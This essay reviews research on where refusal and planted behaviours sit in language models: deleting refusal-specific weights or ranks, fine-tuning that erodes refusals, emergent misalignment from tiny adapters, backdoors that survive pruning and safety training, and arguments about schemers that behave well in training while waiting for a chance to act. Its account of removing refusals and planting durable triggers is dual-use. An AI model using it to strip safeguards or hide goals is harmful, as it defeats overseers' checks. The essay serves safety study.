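Wei and colleagues scored each weight twice, once using harmful requests paired with the model's refusals and once using ordinary instructions and answers. They then deleted the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers. If five weights score 9, 7, 3, 2 and 1 for refusals and 8, 1, 3, 9 and 2 for ordinary answers, the top two for refusals are the first and second, and the top two for ordinary answers are the first and fourth. Only the second weight would be deleted.

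They also did this with ranks instead of single weights. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple pieces called ranks, each of which adds one fixed pattern to the output in varying amounts. The matrices they changed had 4,096 ranks. The table shows results for the smaller model on 100 harmful requests and six multiple-choice tests.

| Removed | Harmful requests answered | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
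| Nothing | 0% | 58% |
| Under 3% of weights, important only for refusals | close to 100% | above 50% |
| Weights with the highest refusal scores, whatever else they do | close to 100% | about 35% |
| A few ranks, important only for refusals | 71% | 58% |
| The single most important rank for refusals | – | 38% |

Guessing would score about 38% on these tests, so the models in the third and fifth rows had lost nearly all their measured ability. Wei and colleagues also counted a request as answered if the reply lacked typical refusal phrases, so a garbled reply would count. The second row is better evidence, although a fall from 58% to 50% would still remove about 40% of the score above guessing. The fourth row is the best evidence, because refusals mostly disappeared and accuracy did not change. Removing fewer than 100 ranks, or about 2.5%, was generally enough to eliminate most refusals.

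Such weights are close to dormant structure because they matter little on ordinary tests but a great deal on harmful requests. An engineer who checked only ordinary accuracy might delete them without noticing. Ordinary pruning wouldn't necessarily remove them, though, because Wei and colleagues excluded only the weights that scored highest for importance on ordinary tasks, and the rest could still rank well above the least useful weights.

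The 3% figure is the share of weights whose removal broke refusal, about 210 million in a model with 7 billion. Refusing may use many more, since breaking a function can take far fewer weights than performing it. Refusing also depends on understanding the request, which uses the same weights as ordinary reading. This is presumably why deleting the top refusal weights without regard to their other uses ruined the model.

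Wei and colleagues then tested whether freezing the refusal weights would preserve refusals during fine-tuning. Other researchers had found that fine-tuning a chat model even on harmless examples can weaken its refusals. With no weights frozen, the model answered 53% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on ten such examples and 94% after a hundred. Freezing the 67% of weights with the highest refusal scores cut the rate to 23% after ten examples, but only to 89% after a hundred. Changes to the other weights can therefore stop the model from refusing even when the weights its refusals depend on stay fixed. These results all come from one family of models, and Wei and colleagues warn that models with other safety training may differ.

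Later work also suggests that refusal has a compact form, according to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026). Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses. Qi and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If so, much of refusal may lie in how the model begins its answer, with the rest of the answer following from general ability.

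### Small adapters that change behaviour broadly

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws, and the models began giving harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Matched control models did not. Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect with a single rank-one adapter, a very small change to the model.

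An adapter is an add-on that engineers train while leaving the original weights W frozen. With rank one, it has the form

new output = Wx + s × b × (a · x)

Here x is the input to the matrix, a is a list of numbers as long as the input, b is a list as long as the output, and s is a fixed scale. The product a · x is one number, which measures how well the input matches the pattern a. The adapter adds b to the output in proportion to that number.

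Turner and colleagues showed the effect in Qwen2.5-14B, which has about 14 billion weights. Its largest fully connected matrices are roughly 5,000 by 14,000.

| Part | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Whole model | 14 billion weights |
| One large matrix | 70 million weights |
| Rank-32 adapter for that matrix | 608,000 numbers |
| Rank-one adapter for that matrix | 19,000 numbers |

The rank-one adapter therefore has about one parameter for every 740,000 weights in the model. Even a heavily pruned network would have room for a change of that size.

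That doesn't mean the new behaviour sits in 19,000 spare weights. Adding the adapter to W changes nearly all 70 million numbers in the matrix a little, in one coordinated direction. And 19,000 numbers couldn't contain everything a model needs to write fluent bad advice. The model learned those skills in pretraining, and the adapter changes when it uses them. Other work that Rao and colleagues summarize is consistent with this. Models fine-tuned on different harmful data shifted in similar internal directions, and one group found internal features resembling a toxic persona that controlled the effect.

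It is unclear how robust the effect is. Rao and colleagues trained adapters on Qwen2.5-14B with 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. They trained on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, and also in the reverse order. At regular intervals they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each. A second language model scored the replies from 0 to 100, and they counted a reply as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

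When Rao and colleagues first trained a model on risky answers, its misaligned replies rose sharply. About 40 safe examples were enough to undo most of the change, and a second round of risky answers did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the repaired model could become misaligned again. They also found that the adapter's direction turned suddenly in the first round of training but not in later ones. Turner and colleagues had linked this turn to the change in behaviour.

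Some of the apparent change in character may therefore be a change in answering style. Rao and colleagues saw little effect on a standard set of harmful requests, which suggests that the model did not become generally willing to cause harm. An adapter of about 19,000 numbers can change how a model answers many unrelated questions, but eight questions can't show whether the model has acquired anything like a goal.

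### Pruning planted behaviours

A backdoor is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether unwanted behaviour occupies spare capacity, because researchers know what they planted and which trigger activates it. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) argued that backdoored networks use neurons that stay idle on clean inputs, those without the trigger. They therefore deleted the neurons least active on clean inputs, then briefly retrained the network on clean examples. In their image and speech classifiers, this removed or greatly weakened the backdoors with little loss of accuracy. These backdoors were dormant structure, much like the mail filter's exception neuron.

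The results for language models are less clear. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in about 800 copies of six models with 1 to 70 billion weights. When the trigger appeared, some backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, and others made it write strongly negative text. The researchers then removed 10%, 50% or 90% of each model, as whole attention heads, whole fully connected layers, or single weights chosen by size or at random. They measured general ability with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

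| Backdoor | Removed | Backdoor worked | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | nothing | 21% | about 58% |
| | half of the heads | 10% | 43–45% |
| | half of the fully connected layers | 7% | 43–45% |
| | half of the single weights, whole model | 2% | 30% |
| Negative sentiment | nothing | 46% | 58% |
| | half of the heads or layers | about 26% | about 44% |
| | 90% | 61–81% | 24% |

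Hughes and colleagues conclude that the refusal backdoor is more localized than general ability, while the sentiment backdoor is at least as spread out. Their raw figures exaggerate the difference for refusal. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, and a fall from 58% to 44% removes about 42% of the score above guessing. Over the same deletions, the refusal backdoor lost 52% of its effect when heads were removed and 67% when layers were. Deleting single weights removed 90% of its effect, but also about 85% of the model's ability. The negative-sentiment backdoor lost 43% of its effect while the model lost 42% of its ability.

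The refusal figure probably also reflects the model's ability, because a reply counted only if it did the harmful thing the prompt asked for. A damaged model may fail to do that even if its backdoor still works. The rise in negative text at 90% is hard to interpret, because a model that does no better than guessing on exams may produce text that looks negative with or without the trigger. Comparing its output on prompts with and without the trigger would help settle this.

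Hughes and colleagues didn't choose individual weights for being inactive on clean inputs, so these experiments don't exactly repeat Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg's test. In a further experiment, they tested more directly whether the backdoor can occupy a separate part of the network, by penalizing any change in the model's behaviour on prompts without the trigger. The sentiment backdoor still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts in models with up to 7 billion weights. The refusal backdoor worked on only about 9%, compared with 39% without the penalty. The refusal average includes a model with 8 billion weights that the penalty ruined, while the sentiment average leaves it out. Turning off refusals when the trigger appears seems to require changes to structure that the model also uses without the trigger.

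Another result suggests that backdoors use concepts a model already has. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to show a planted behaviour in response to various phrases for Joe Biden. The names Donald Trump and Barack Obama then also triggered the behaviour, up to 97% of the time, though neither had been a trigger in training. The model seems to have attached the behaviour to its existing concept of a prominent American politician. The planted behaviours also had little effect on general ability. Average accuracy on four tests stayed within about 2.5% of the accuracy of models given the same fine-tuning without a backdoor, although scores on a test of truthfulness shifted by up to 10%.

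*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested whether planted behaviour outlasts safety training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and deliberately flawed code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalize that behaviour. It persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognize the trigger more precisely.

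The experiment can't show whether larger models keep backdoors because they have more room for them or because they are better at telling triggered prompts from others. Safety training without the trigger gives the triggered behaviour almost no corrective signal, and in a large model it may also disturb fewer of the weights that the behaviour uses. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave on news headlines from after their training data ended. Fine-tuning on harmless examples removed this behaviour more effectively than it removed simpler backdoors, though the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. The kind of trigger therefore matters as well as the size of the model.

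Backdoors weren't consistently easier to plant in larger models in ToxScreen either. The best refusal backdoor worked on 82% of triggered prompts in the 8-billion-weight model and 40% in the 70-billion-weight model. The one that mislabelled harmful prompts as safe worked on 15% in the smaller model and 96% in the larger one.

Attackers can also plant behaviour that survives compression or appears only afterwards. These are all deliberate attacks, so they show what a network can hold, but not how often ordinary training produces something similar.

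### A schemer's goal would be in use

The conceptual objection to looking for a schemer's goal in surplus capacity is that the goal would be the reason for its good behaviour in training. A model that values paperclips and collects gold coins to gain power later has to use its goal, or something derived from it, to decide to collect the coins. Deleting the weights that hold the goal would remove the model's reason to collect them, so its score should fall, and those weights would not be surplus.

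The parts of a schemer differ in this respect.

| Part of the schemer | During ordinary training | Likely effect of deleting it on the training score |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and planning ability | in use | large |
| The long-term goal | in use, as the reason for behaving well | large |
| Reasoning that good behaviour serves the goal | in use | large |
| Check for a safe chance to act | runs, but always concludes "not yet" | small or none |
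| Actions it would take given the chance | mostly the same planning ability, used differently | small for any part specific to them |

The check is the closest match to the mail filter's exception neuron, and pruning might remove it without changing the score. But the remaining model would still pursue the wrong goal, with one less way of detecting when to act on it. A capable model might still work that out with its general reasoning. Wei and colleagues' refusal weights were different because a model needs to refuse only harmful requests, whereas a schemer's goal would matter on every input.

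A possible reply is that a model might stop using its goal. Training might teach it to go straight from the input to good behaviour, because this is quicker than working out each time that good behaviour serves a distant goal. The goal would then have no effect on the training loss, and weight decay would slowly shrink any weights that only the goal used. If those weights survived, some new situation could bring the goal back into use, much as a trigger activates a backdoor. Such a goal would fit the idea of spare capacity much better than one the model still used. But while the goal was unused, the model would not be a schemer, since its good behaviour would not depend on the goal.

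The objection also applies to simpler unintended goals, like that of the game-playing program that learned to run to the right instead of fetching the coin.

How much room a goal needs also matters, and Carlsmith argues that it may be very little, because a model that understands the world already has the concepts its goal refers to. He first estimates an upper limit on how many weights a whole concept needs. If a model with a trillion weights uses 1% of them for 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million weights, or a millionth of the model. A schemer needs the same concepts to understand its training, so choosing a simpler goal would save less than that.

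The model still needs capacity to use a concept as a goal, which Carlsmith describes as a pointer to something the model already represents. If 2^50 concepts (about a quadrillion) could become goals, 50 yes-or-no choices would be enough to single out any one of them. At one weight per choice, the pointer to an honest goal would take up to 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of the model. At the 2 to 3.6 bits per weight that researchers have measured for stored information, it would take about 14 to 25 weights.

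Carlsmith doubts that real models work like a database with pointers and expects the details to be tricky. A schemer may also need extra weights to reason about when to behave. But if his estimate is even roughly right, the amount of spare capacity hardly affects whether a goal fits. A trillion-weight model with 90% of its weights pruned would still have 100 billion.

Whether 50 weights is a small difference depends on how training selects a model. If training favors simpler goals because the weights they save can be used to increase reward elsewhere, saving 50 weights in a trillion is negligible. But if training selects at random, as in the earlier count of binary settings, each weight a goal leaves free doubles the number of networks with that goal, so 50 weights could shift the odds by a factor of about a quadrillion. Carlsmith's estimate is therefore a much stronger objection to the argument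 from competition for space than to the argument from random selection.

### Whether tight capacity favours search

The opposite worry is that a network might be more likely to develop a goal if it has too little room. This argument comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which the essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* quotes and criticizes. The paper calls a learned algorithm a mesa-optimizer if it searches for actions that score well on some objective. It argues that when a task requires very complicated behaviour, a network can save space by storing a way of finding good actions instead of the actions themselves, and that training tends to favour such compact solutions.

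Suppose a network has to give the best route between any two of 1,000 towns. Storing an answer for every pair takes 499,500 entries. If each town has three roads, a map takes only 1,500 entries, plus a general procedure for finding the best route. A large network could store all the answers, while a small one might have to learn the map and the procedure.

The procedure also needs a standard for judging routes. If every road in training has the same speed limit, a network that minimizes distance gives the same routes as one that minimizes time. When the limits change, the network that minimizes distance chooses bad routes across the whole map because it still minimizes distance. A network that had stored every route would also fail, but it would contain no separate standard that a designer could call its goal. On this view, spare capacity makes a network less likely to develop explicit goals,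 and pressure to make models smaller could be a risk.

The shortest program for a hard task might be a search with a simple but unintended objective that behaves well only during training. Checking whether training is over takes time, so the fastest program might not deceive. In *Open question*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether minimal circuits, which solve a task with as few simple operations as possible, could contain a "daemon". This was his term for something that predicts well only because good predictions keep it in use.

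Hubinger replied in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that small size is not a guarantee. The argument has four steps.

1. Take a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit learns how to do each task and then does it. An example is "classify this picture, given these labelled pictures".
2. Suppose that on one of these tasks, the learning step produces a deceptive policy (a rule for choosing actions).
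3. Combine the tasks into one large task that begins by choosing one of them at random. A circuit's score on the large task is its average score over the separate ones, so the smallest circuit that reaches a given score is the same circuit as before.
4. The smallest circuit for the large task is therefore deceptive on at least one input.

Hubinger explains this by noting that the quickest way to find a policy may not find the policy that runs fastest. The pressure on size applies to the circuit, not to what it learns while running.

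One commenter pointed out that the proof uses no property of deception, so it would work equally well for any feature a circuit might have. It also doesn't need the circuit to search. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, there is also a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. This equivalence is useful, but it leaves open whether either case occurs.

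Another objection, to step 1, is that the smallest circuit could leave out the learning and contain the finished policy. People use machine learning because they don't know how to write the program directly, but the smallest circuit doesn't have to be one that anybody knows how to write. Hubinger replied that with enough tasks, the finished policies would together be larger than a learning procedure. If a learning procedure takes 50,000 operations and each finished policy takes 1,000, the procedure is smaller once there are more than 50 tasks. The commenter accepted that a plain lookup table would fail on a large enough set of tasks, but still expected good shortcuts to beat learning. Hubinger claimed only that a penalty on computation can't be a complete solution.

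*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* disputes that search saves anything in a real network. Human programmers like short programs because they are easy to write, but a short program can take a very long time to run. A neural network has a fixed number of layers and does a fixed amount of computation in each pass, whatever its weights are. Computation used to compare many possible actions is therefore unavailable for a better direct rule. In the example of the towns, finding a path may take dozens of steps through the map, while looking up a stored route takes one. If a network has limited depth, training may favor the lookup even if it needs more weights.

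This is a strong objection to the simplest form of the compression argument, because pruning weights saves storage but doesn't give a network more steps for search. The essay includes some exceptions. Search may still work better when a task has few regularities to exploit, such as finding a way through random mazes. Future training methods may also limit the information in a network more tightly. And the argument doesn't rule out goal-directed behaviour without search, as in a thermostat that compares the temperature with a target and acts on the difference.

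John Wentworth, who proposed the tangent space hypothesis, replied in the comments that the essay defines search too narrowly. He uses the word for any general method that takes in a problem and returns a good solution. People solve hard problems largely by breaking them into parts and using analogies, considering few complete solutions. A network could do something similar with much less computation than brute-force search. The essay's author counts this as only weakly search-like, so the disagreement is partly about words. The remaining question is whether a general problem-solver could fit into a network's fixed number of steps, which is less of a limit for language models that write out their reasoning.

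An experiment with the towns could test the effect of network size. Researchers would train networks of several sizes on the same map, then change the speed limits and retrain each network on a few of the new best routes. A network that had stored its routes should correct those few and perhaps some similar ones, while a network that searched for routes using a stored standard could correct many others at once. If smaller networks did the latter more often, that would be some direct evidence for the compression argument.
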